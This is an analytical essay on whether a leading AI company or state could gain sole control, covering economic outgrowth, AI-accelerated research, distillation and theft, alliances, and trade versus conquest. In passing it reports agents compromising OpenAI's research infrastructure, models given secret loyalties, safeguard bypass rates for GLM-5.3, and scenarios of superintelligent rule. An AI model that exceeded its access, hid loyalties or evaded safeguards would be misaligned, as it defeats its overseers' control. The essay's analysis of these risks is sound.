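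Another objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't have this problem, because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. The second reply is stronger, because allies who united against a common enemy have often quarrelled once the enemy was gone.

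Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying, and he is unsure whether it would.

The leader could also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have an economy vastly larger than Earth's. Davidson doesn't settle whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of those resources, since others might foresee this and insist on their share. But space may do more to preserve a lead than to create one, because even dividing it in proportion to output could make a temporary lead last. Suppose the leader's technology temporarily gave it 90% of world output. Technology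 would eventually reach its limits, the others would catch up, and the leader's share would fall. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system in the meantime, it could keep its 90% share of output.

Economic dominance alone wouldn't make the leader a singleton. If it couldn't disarm other countries' nuclear weapons or defend against them, it would be only an extremely rich hegemon. But it would have an enormous budget for solving that problem, and perhaps plenty of time.

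Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. In his rough example, it then acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, so overtaking the world would take nearly nine years. He later decided he should have considered the AI that exists after a burst of rapid software improvement, which could make capital double much faster. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, partly because the government would have strong reasons to step in, as MacAskill and Hadshar also expect.

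### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's figures, by mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organization. Before June they had done less work than the humans. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

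A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The median researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, which is consistent with Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

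Spending on agents could double every month without research getting much faster. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. High-level planning still makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents do, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Researchers are running more experiments than ever, but the company also has much more computing power than it did in 2025.

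Anthropic has described a way a lead could compound. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train an equally good model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power do the work of 100. Multipliers stack, so two fourfold ones would cut the computing power needed by a factor of 16. Anthropic believes that multipliers are hard for competitors to replicate, and that Claude, its AI model, will be able to find them entirely by itself, at an accelerating rate. If that happened, *b* might well be negative. But this is a prediction from a company with an interest in persuading people that its lead will last, and multipliers could become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

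However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Argon, scored above that trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

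Google's leaders have been more excited. According to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report from the same month, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company's AI development was accelerating and that its models had begun to help build their successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design and train its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

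The disagreement is partly about wording, because a model can help build its successor, as the safety report also found, without making the whole process much faster. But Brin's claim that development is accelerating is hard to reconcile with a finding of no significant acceleration. The safety report is better evidence because it assessed the whole process, whereas Brin was speaking at a discussion about a new product. However, a company might prefer not to find an acceleration that would call for stricter safeguards. Kavukcuoglu spoke several weeks later, so things may have changed by then.

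The 凤凰网 report also covers a study by the AI company Gladstone AI, whose interviewees came mostly from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the interviewees expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. That would matter most for sole control if one company started well before the others. If they all started at about the same time, each would speed up and the time gaps between them might hardly change.

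A leader might also slow down on purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In the summer, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. Stopping all progress for two weeks would leave a company about 3% less capable than it would otherwise have been if capability doubled every year, and more than a quarter less capable if it doubled every month. The faster AI improves, the more a leader gives up by pausing for safety, unless its rivals pause too.

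## Does the spread of AI capability keep rivals strong enough to resist?

Rivals can catch up with the leading AI project if it slows down, but they can also gain on it when it doesn't, by using its work. They can read its papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers or steal the models. If capability spreads fast enough, no project will get far enough ahead to rule alone.

### How capability spreads

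Rivals can learn from a leader most easily by reading what it publishes. The leader can stop publishing its methods and still read everyone else's papers, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the big AI companies still follow the academic literature. But secrecy also has drawbacks for the leader, because researchers who want public credit may work elsewhere and outsiders can't improve methods they haven't seen.

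Researchers also pass on what they know when they gossip with friends at other companies or change jobs. A leader can pay them to stay. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. A leader can also divide the work so that few people know the whole method, but then colleagues learn less from one another. AI might eventually stop this spread of knowledge by itself, since an AI system can't take a job with a competitor. Hadshar suggests in *Extreme power concentration* that AI systems may replace more and more of the employees inside leading organizations.

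Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies once it is released. A leader can keep its own weights private, losing little beyond the goodwill and free improvements that openness brings, but it can't stop other companies from releasing theirs. Its government could ban releases at home, but that would hurt researchers who need the weights and have no effect abroad. Further releases depend largely on the strategies of companies that are behind, and these change. Meta championed open models in 2024 and has wavered since.

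A rival can learn from a closed model too, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this lets a company reach similar capability with several times less computing power. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller models, and MiniMax, another Chinese company, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. But small copies lose a lot of ability. On AIME, a mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Strong reasoning also seems to require training by trial and error, which a rival has to do for itself.

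NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their strategy, and of saving time and money as a result. According to the agencies, the companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, send requests through a grey market of intermediaries, and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. American companies can close accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but the only sure defence is to keep the best models in-house or sell them only to a few trusted customers, which gives up income that could pay for more chips.

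The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disputes that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation. He points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had tightened their defences against it. This is good evidence against total dependence, but Chinese progress could still depend largely on distillation, since Moonshot could have kept using answers it had already collected, and the new defences may not have worked very well.

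Espionage can transfer much more at once. A model's weights are a computer file, so a thief who copies it gets the result of the whole training run for almost nothing. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. A leader can isolate its computers, screen its staff and limit who may handle the weights, but these measures slow research and make it harder to serve customers from many data centres. The thief still needs chips to run the model, as the Soviet Union needed plutonium for its bomb, and gets nothing that the leader develops after the theft.

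Stolen or purchased AI might not be loyal to its new owner. Hadshar describes how a developer could give its models secret loyalties that less advanced outsiders would struggle to detect. A country whose army ran on such models might seem to have kept up with the leader, but be unable to rely on them when it tried to resist.

Finally, rivals can rediscover a method independently. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Just knowing that something is possible makes it worth a serious attempt. To prevent rediscovery, a leader would have to hide the breakthrough or deny rivals the chips they need to copy it. Hiding it means not selling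 it, and withholding chips means losing chip sales and encouraging rivals to make their own.

Epoch AI doubts that all these channels together can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leader also gains ideas and researchers from its rivals.

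Most of the channels through which capability spreads are open partly because today's leaders need customers. A project close to an intelligence explosion, with a government paying its bills and AI doing its research, could give up sales, publications and most of its staff with much less to lose. Capability might therefore spread well for years and then stop just when a singleton became possible.

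### How far behind are the followers?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and its lag grew by a day each day after that.

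The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it between OpenAI's models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

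It isn't clear whether open-weight models are catching up with the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The measured gap also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. For rivalry between states, the gap between countries is more relevant. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

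All of these are what *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls backward-looking gaps. They measure the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It could be much longer if the follower runs short of chips, or shorter if it finds a better method.

They also cover only disclosed models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, rivals would soon match its released ones, and the measured gap would shrink to zero while the real gap grew.

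We couldn't infer much about power even from an accurate gap in months, because the size of the lead depends on how fast capability is doubling. Hardware ownership also matters, because a country with more chips can run more copies of the same model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about seven copies for each Chinese one.

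This shortage can also be measured as a time lag. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If each country's total keeps growing at that rate, China will take ln(7.2)/ln(2.5), or a little over two years, to reach the amount the United States has now. China could be only months behind in models but two years behind in the computing capacity to use them.

But competing companies own the chips in the United States, and Chinese companies can rent some of that computing power or smuggle chips home. The American government, or one company, would have the full sevenfold advantage only if it took control of all the chips and cut foreigners off.

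### Two weaker powers against one

Rivals that can't catch up with the strongest power might still be able to resist it by forming an alliance. Suppose three powers have strengths of 45, 30 and 25, allies can add their strengths, and the stronger side wins any conflict. The strongest power can beat either of the others alone, but together they have 55 and can block it. Any two of the three can beat the third. The Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one, therefore gives each of them a third of the power, even though the strongest is almost twice as strong as the weakest.

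The two weaker powers have good reason to combine. If the strongest absorbed the power with 30, the last one would face 75 with 25. This is why Waltz expected states to balance against a would-be ruler. Hadshar similarly argues that even most of today's powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, since they might lose out to a rival.

However, the coalition's margin is small. If the allies wasted 20% of their combined strength on duplicated work and quarrels over command, they would have only 44 left and would lose.

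The leader could also outgrow its two rivals before they form an alliance. Suppose the leader's strength doubles every six months and theirs every twelve. The leader would overtake the two combined after about three and a half months, when each side has a strength of 67. An alliance that took six months to negotiate would come too late, even though it would have been strong enough on the day the talks began.

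Secrecy has much the same effect. If the leader appears to have a strength of 45, judging by its public models, but its private models raise that to 60, the other two may feel safe with a combined 55 and not prepare for a fight until they have already lost. Hadshar worries that very fast progress, confusing information and deliberate deception could leave people unable to understand what is happening in time to act in their own interests.

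The leader could also bribe one of them to stand aside while it conquers the other. Suppose it offers the weakest power 35 units of the world's resources, instead of its present 25. The weakest power gains if the leader keeps its word, but after the conquest nobody can force the leader to do so, and it could take everything. The weakest power should therefore accept only if it thinks the chance that the leader will keep its promise is above 25/35, or about 71%.

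That calculation assumes that the middle power will keep resisting the leader. If the weakest power expects the middle one to make its own deal, even a doubtful promise is better than facing the other two alone. Each of the two might therefore accept a bad offer for fear that the other will accept first. They can resist the leader as long as they trust each other, but a rumour of secret talks could be enough to break the alliance.

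A leader might make its offer more believable by giving up some control instead of promising money. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that countries in a joint AGI project should have fixed, weighted voting power, so that no country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population. A voting share would be worth more than a promise if the AI systems obeyed the vote. Such a deal might be fairer than conquest, but it would still break up the balancing coalition. With the middle power inside the project, the weakest would again have 25 against 75.

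AI could also help the weaker side form alliances. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, proposes that AI agents could find and negotiate agreements among many parties much more easily than people can. It also proposes that agents able to read one another's code could check in advance whether each would keep its side of an agreement. Such agents might shorten six months of talks to days and make secret side deals harder. But the allies would need to trust the agents, which would be difficult if the leader had built them.

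Competition between countries can also reduce the number of independent powers inside each one. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, the American government fears that China will overtake it and merges all American AI development under one council. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Its executives gradually become powerful enough to dictate terms to other nations, because the merger removed the domestic competitors that might have stopped them.

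### Threats to withhold parts or go to war

Weaker powers can resist the leader without matching its strength if they can hurt it badly enough. Forethought's analysis considers two threats, withholding chipmaking parts and going to war, which differ in who can make each threat and how quickly it works.

A small country could threaten to withhold essential parts. A sum of countries' strengths doesn't reflect this, because a country with a strength of 2 could still have the only factory that makes some essential machine. But withholding parts works slowly, since the leader would keep all the chips it already had. If the leader's computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold per year, a complete halt would leave it with 40% of what it would have had after one year. That could decide a race lasting several years, but probably not an intelligence explosion that took a few months and ran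 mostly on existing chips. A leader that saw the threat coming could also stockpile parts or start making its own.

War would act faster, but it could ruin the country that started it, so the leader might not believe the threat. The threat is most believable from a country that expects to lose its independence anyway and still has weapons the leader can't stop. Such a country has a reason to strike before the leader's defences improve, and it might do so on poor evidence. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* calls this a first-strike instability.

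Even if the leader gave in, one copy of the weights would restore the balance only until the leader trained its next model. The other countries would have to demand continuing access, have enough chips to use it, and keep their threat credible for as long as the agreement lasted. Such threats could still gain them time, which might be enough if progress is about to slow down.

### When dangerous technology spreads too

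The spread of capability that keeps rivals strong can also give many more people destructive tools. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues explain that Anthropic tried to prepare for such models by first giving its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similarly strong abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic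 has a commercial interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to prevent misuse when it tested earlier open-weight models.

Defenders have had mixed success so far. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that some people called "Black October". Emergency teams were strained, but Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people and resources were going into repairs.

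Weapons that could kill millions would be a much stronger argument for central control. If each holder of such a weapon had an independent 0.01% chance of using it each year, the chance of an attack in a given year would be about 0.05% with five holders and 63% with 10,000. Deterrence might restrain governments, but not someone who doesn't mind dying or expects to stay anonymous. A singleton could search for such weapons everywhere and stop anyone from building them.

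Stopping the spread might not require a singleton, however. A few great powers could each police their own territory and share what they learned, as long as none policed carelessly or sheltered attackers. If one did, the others would have to tolerate the danger or overrule that country by force. An agency that could reliably overrule any country by force would be very close to a singleton.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* replies that central control would attract ruthless people who want to run it. The post instead favours making targets harder to attack. One of its examples is seL4, a small operating-system core that isolates the parts of a system from one another, so that a hacker who breaks into one can't reach the rest. Mathematical proofs show that the isolation works. Hardening targets is a much more convincing answer for software than for biology, because developers can repair a program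 everywhere within weeks, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly.

AISI treats the gap between leader and followers as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities. A longer gap helps defenders prepare, but it also gives the leader more time to turn its advantage into sole control. Sharing advanced AI among only a handful of governments would avoid some of this conflict, though those governments would have to trust one another and guard the weights well.

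Open weights are a poor substitute for such sharing. Almost anyone can afford a $1,000 attack on a browser, but a country needs vast numbers of chips, factories and robots to match the leader's army or economy. Open release may therefore spread the ability to do damage much more widely than the ability to resist a leader. If an attack using freely available AI killed enough people, frightened governments might accept the leader's offer to police everyone's computers, and the leader would never face a balancing coalition.

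## Do gains from trade give the strongest power a reason to leave others alone?

Even if no coalition could stop the strongest power from conquering the others, it might leave them alone because it gains more by trading with them. A well-known result in economics suggests that the strongest power can gain from trade however weak the other side is.

### Comparative advantage

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the result with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Alone, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both end up with the same food, but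 Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Freedonia gains from trade even though it is better at making both foods. In the time Freedonia takes to make 10 hotdogs, it could have made 22.5 buns. Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make 10 hotdogs, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs.

Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than self-sufficiency, but not that it is better than conquest. The LessWrong post *why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory assumes each side can refuse to trade. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but he could keep all the gains. Horses could never refuse to trade. According to a comment on the post, their number in the United States fell from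 about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, as engines took over their work.

### When conquest pays

Suppose a weaker power holds 10 units of wealth, trade with it is worth 2 to the stronger power, and conquering it would cost *C*. Conquest brings in 10 − *C*, so it pays whenever *C* is below 8. (All of these are totals over time, since trade and conquered land both bring in income every year.)

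Conquest often yields much less than this suggests. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman argues that the strong don't simply take everything today because conquest is expensive, the most important resource is often the other person, and enslaving people destroys much of the value they produce. If the conqueror ends up with only *U* usable units, and trade is worth *T*, it gains more from conquest than from trade when *C* is below *U* − *T*. The numbers below are only illustrations.

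| Situation | *U* | *T* | Conquest pays if *C* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything survives conquest | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Most of the wealth is people's skills | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AI workers can replace the people | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, but the defender can wreck half | 5 | 1 | 4 |

AI could raise *U* because a conqueror could put copies of its own AI workers on the land it took. *AGI & War*, a forum post, gives the example of the United States invading Mexico. Today, an invasion would destroy much of what Mexicans produce, and the United States would lose an important trading partner. After AGI, human labor would be cheap, and most of the value would be in natural resources and other property, which are much easier to steal. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about European settlers, who could gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them.

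The value of trade, *T*, could fall for a related reason. Skilled people can earn a lot because they are scarce, but *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) notes that anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI worker. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that wages would converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. People might still find work, but a trading partner would lose little by doing without them. Trade in minerals or energy could remain valuable, but a conqueror could take those by force.

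The effect on *C* is less clear. Robot soldiers would spare the attacker's population, but the defender could have its own. A defender could also design its computers to become useless if captured, which is the last case in the table. That works better for machines than for land or sunlight, and the attacker has to believe the defender would do it.

Small changes in *C* could have large effects if there are many weak powers. Suppose each holds 10 units, trade with each is worth 2, and conquering one uses up 270 divided by the stronger power's strength. At a strength of 30, conquest uses up 9 units for a net gain of 1, so the stronger power trades with all of them. If its strength grows to 34, conquest uses up only 7.9, and the net gain of 2.1 exceeds the value of trade. Each victory then adds to its strength, so the next conquest uses up less. The other powers might prevent this by agreeing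 to punish the first conquest, which Hoffman calls policing, but then the agreement protects them rather than the trade.

The stronger power might not have to fight. If *C* is 3 and the stronger power is sure to win, war would leave it with 7 and the weaker power with nothing. Both would do better if the weaker power handed over 8 and kept 2, though the weaker power would still lose most of what it had.

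### Would one owner be more efficient than many?

Gains from trade would also give the strongest power less reason to leave others alone if a single organisation could produce everything more cheaply than separate trading partners. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI could make this possible. Economies of scale are savings that come with size, such as when a company spreads the cost of a factory over more customers. Companies eventually stop growing, partly because the people inside them want different things. Managers hide bad news, employees pursue their own careers, and owners have to pay for monitoring.

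AGI workers that were all aligned to the chief executive would have no such conflicts. They could ask one another for information and get honest answers. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. Some countries might then put all their industry under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused.

In the comments, Rohin Shah replied that communication still takes time and effort when people share goals. When he worked in large companies, his problem was that the company's plan was too big and complex to understand, not that he disagreed with it. Dai answered that a giant company could run its divisions like separate businesses and step in only when coordination was worthwhile. Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem, but Dai still had some doubt because Robin Hanson had said that even agents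 with identical values can coordinate badly.

Imas and colleagues have a model that shows how much depends on this. In their example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is proportional to

*e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1),

where *c* measures how well the workers coordinate. The first factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The second is the cost of coordinating more people. Output per worker is highest when *m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. If *c* is 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. If *c* is 0.95, it is 34, and if *c* is 0.99, it is 174. Once *c* reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and only the size of the market limits it.

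AI agents don't seem to have reached that point. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, which is old evidence for AI. But they also report that OpenAI's researchers, who have run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, still find it hard to get the agents to divide up the work rather than work separately. Unlike people, copies of one model can share their entire working state, so *c* could plausibly pass 1 later.

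AI might not favour one giant owner. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how better coordination could suddenly replace many specialised firms with a few large ones operating across many industries. *The Headless Firm* (2026) responds to this kind of argument that AI also makes it cheaper for firms to deal with one another. A specialist can spread the cost of keeping its AI up to date across many clients, while a firm that does everything for itself can't. If buying from outsiders becomes almost as easy as giving orders to one's own staff, a small country could get most of the benefits of scale through trade, without joining a larger one.

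Shah, like MacAskill and Hadshar, worried more about governments than about companies. Dai thought that once giant companies became more efficient, competition between countries would weaken the laws that limit companies' power. He granted that fear of concentrated power would help preserve those laws in some countries.

### Do inefficient states disappear?

Inefficient companies go bankrupt, but Shah asked what would make an inefficient country disappear. North Korea, for example, has survived for decades next to a much richer neighbour. Dai replied that without war, inefficient countries would survive but control less and less of the world's resources and have little influence on how the universe turned out.

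How far they fall behind depends on whether centralisation makes an economy grow faster or only makes it larger. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and the centralised one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8%. The slower country's share of their combined output would fall to 14% after a century and to 1% after 250 years. But if centralisation raised output once by 20% and growth rates stayed equal, the other country would keep a 45% share indefinitely. Removing waste sounds more like a one-off gain, although a country that reinvested what it saved might also grow faster.

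Economic dominance alone doesn't make a singleton, so Dai's argument also depends on military competition. He noted that many Western intellectuals once expected the Soviet Union's planned economy to outperform free markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

### Reasons to trade that could last

If AI made every economy equally good at producing everything, comparative advantage in labour might disappear. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers which other reasons for trade would survive in a technologically mature society. Disagreement about the future would probably become a less common reason to trade. Investors often trade because one expects a price to rise and the other expects it to fall, and superintelligent advisers might bring their forecasts closer together.

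Moorhouse and MacAskill expect several other differences to remain:

- Some groups may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space.
- Some may care especially about our own solar system, while others are just as happy with a distant galaxy.
- Some may want resources soon, perhaps to help people who are already alive, while others are willing to wait.
- Some may be readier to take risks, such as claiming a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

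AI workers can't remove these differences, because the differences come from what people want, not from what people can make. Such differences could also reduce the temptation to conquer. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines one group that needs planets for their iron and another that needs stars for their energy. Suppose each of two powers controls 50 stars and 50 planets. The stronger values a star at 3 and a planet at 1, and the weaker has the opposite tastes. The stronger starts with 200 units of value and has 300 after swapping all its planets for the other's stars. Conquest would give it 400, minus whatever the war used up or destroyed. Without trade, the stronger would gain from conquest if those losses were below 200, but with trade they would have to be below 100.

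If the stronger power cared only about stars, trade would give it every star, and it would have nothing left to fight for. But if both powers had the same linear values, they would have nothing useful to swap, and trade wouldn't reduce the temptation to fight. Values that are similar but not identical can also leave little room for a bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both value worship but want to worship different gods.

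Attitudes to risk also affect the choice between trade and war, because a war might be lost. Most people would prefer half of a fortune to a coin toss for all of it. Tomasik describes an unusual agent that has the opposite preference because it values a happy brain in proportion to the square of the brain's size. To this agent, half of the universe's matter would be worth a quarter as much as all of it, so it would rather take an even chance of winning everything.

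Time preference could work against independence. If an impatient power kept selling its claims on future resources, a patient one might eventually own nearly everything without using force.

### Independent powers or independent owners?

None of these reasons for trade requires the traders to have armies. People in the same country trade constantly because they own and want different things, and courts enforce their contracts. A singleton could let billions of owners do the same. It might get more trade than a multipolar world, where each power has to worry that the others will cheat. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, which would narrow that difference. Either way, the benefits of trade, including moral trade, support having many owners, which is a much weaker claim than that there should be many powers.

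The owners would still depend on the ruler to respect their property. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and is too strong for them to resist. It never pays for what it could take, but it might choose to tax people instead of plundering them, because people who lose everything stop producing. Suppose plunder brings in 10 units this year and 1 in each later year, while taxes bring in 3 every year. Let *δ* be the value to the ruler today of one unit next year. Taxing is better if

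*δ*(10 − 1) ≥ 10 − 3,

so *δ* must be at least 0.78. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate, so that people would invest more and it would have more to tax.

This argument is weakest when AI can replace human workers, because it assumes that the ruler needs people to produce things. If the ruler could remove the owners and use AI workers to get 4 units a year from the same land, it would do better by plundering, however patient it was. Thompson replies that even a superintelligence might leave simple work to people so that it could spend its time on harder problems. But it could run another copy of itself for the simple work, so this protects people only if feeding and housing them costs less than running the copy.

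A patient ruler may treat its subjects more gently than an impatient one, but patience also makes conquest more attractive. Suppose the weaker power's land would yield 0.5 units a year after conquest, compared with 0.1 from trade. If the stronger power discounts the future at 5% a year, the extra 0.4 units a year are worth 8 units in total, as in the first example. At 1% a year they are worth 40, so a more patient power would accept losses five times as large in a war to gain the land.

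Independent powers at least let owners leave a bad ruler. In another version of Thompson's model, several superintelligences rule different areas, and people can move some of their production to a rival. Each ruler then takes less so that people will stay. This protection would disappear if the rulers colluded or if the rivals no longer wanted the people trying to leave.

### Why trade can't secure peace

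Trade also affects how strong each side will be in a later war. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that might fight in the future and must divide their income between consumption, saving and weapons. The smaller country gains relatively more from trade, and it spends a larger share of that gain on weapons. If the countries are unequal enough, the larger one does better by refusing to trade. Trade can therefore help a weak power to raise *C*, but the strongest power may anticipate this and refuse to trade.

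Countries may also keep trading while they prepare to fight. Garfinkel and colleagues describe how trade between Britain and Germany nearly doubled after 1900 and grew by 10% between 1912 and 1913, even though Britain had begun preparing for a possible war in 1912. British shipbuilders used German metal, and Germany's industry, which supported its naval expansion, used raw materials from British colonies. The two countries went to war in 1914 despite having a lot to lose.

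A trade agreement can't stop the stronger side from attacking once the cost of conquest falls. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that a powerful state without institutional constraints can't credibly promise to leave a weaker one its economic gains, and that this makes war more likely. In the first example, a weaker power is safe if conquest costs 9, because the stronger power gains more from trade than from conquest. But if new weapons might later bring the cost down to 5, trade won't remove the weaker power's reason to strike first. Trade can make peace worthwhile for both sides, but the weaker side also needs defences or allies that will last after the stronger side no longer needs its goods.

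## Could rivals merge into a singleton by agreement?

A trade agreement can't protect a weak country once conquest becomes easy, but a union with its own armed forces might. The stronger country could have a reason to join too, because a war would destroy some of what it hoped to win.

### Why a deal can beat war

Suppose two powers, A and B, both want the same 100 units of resources. A would win a war with probability 60%, but the fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. A can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. If they divide the resources 60 to 40 instead, both do better. Any division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is better than war for both sides, and the width of that range equals the 20 units the war would have destroyed.

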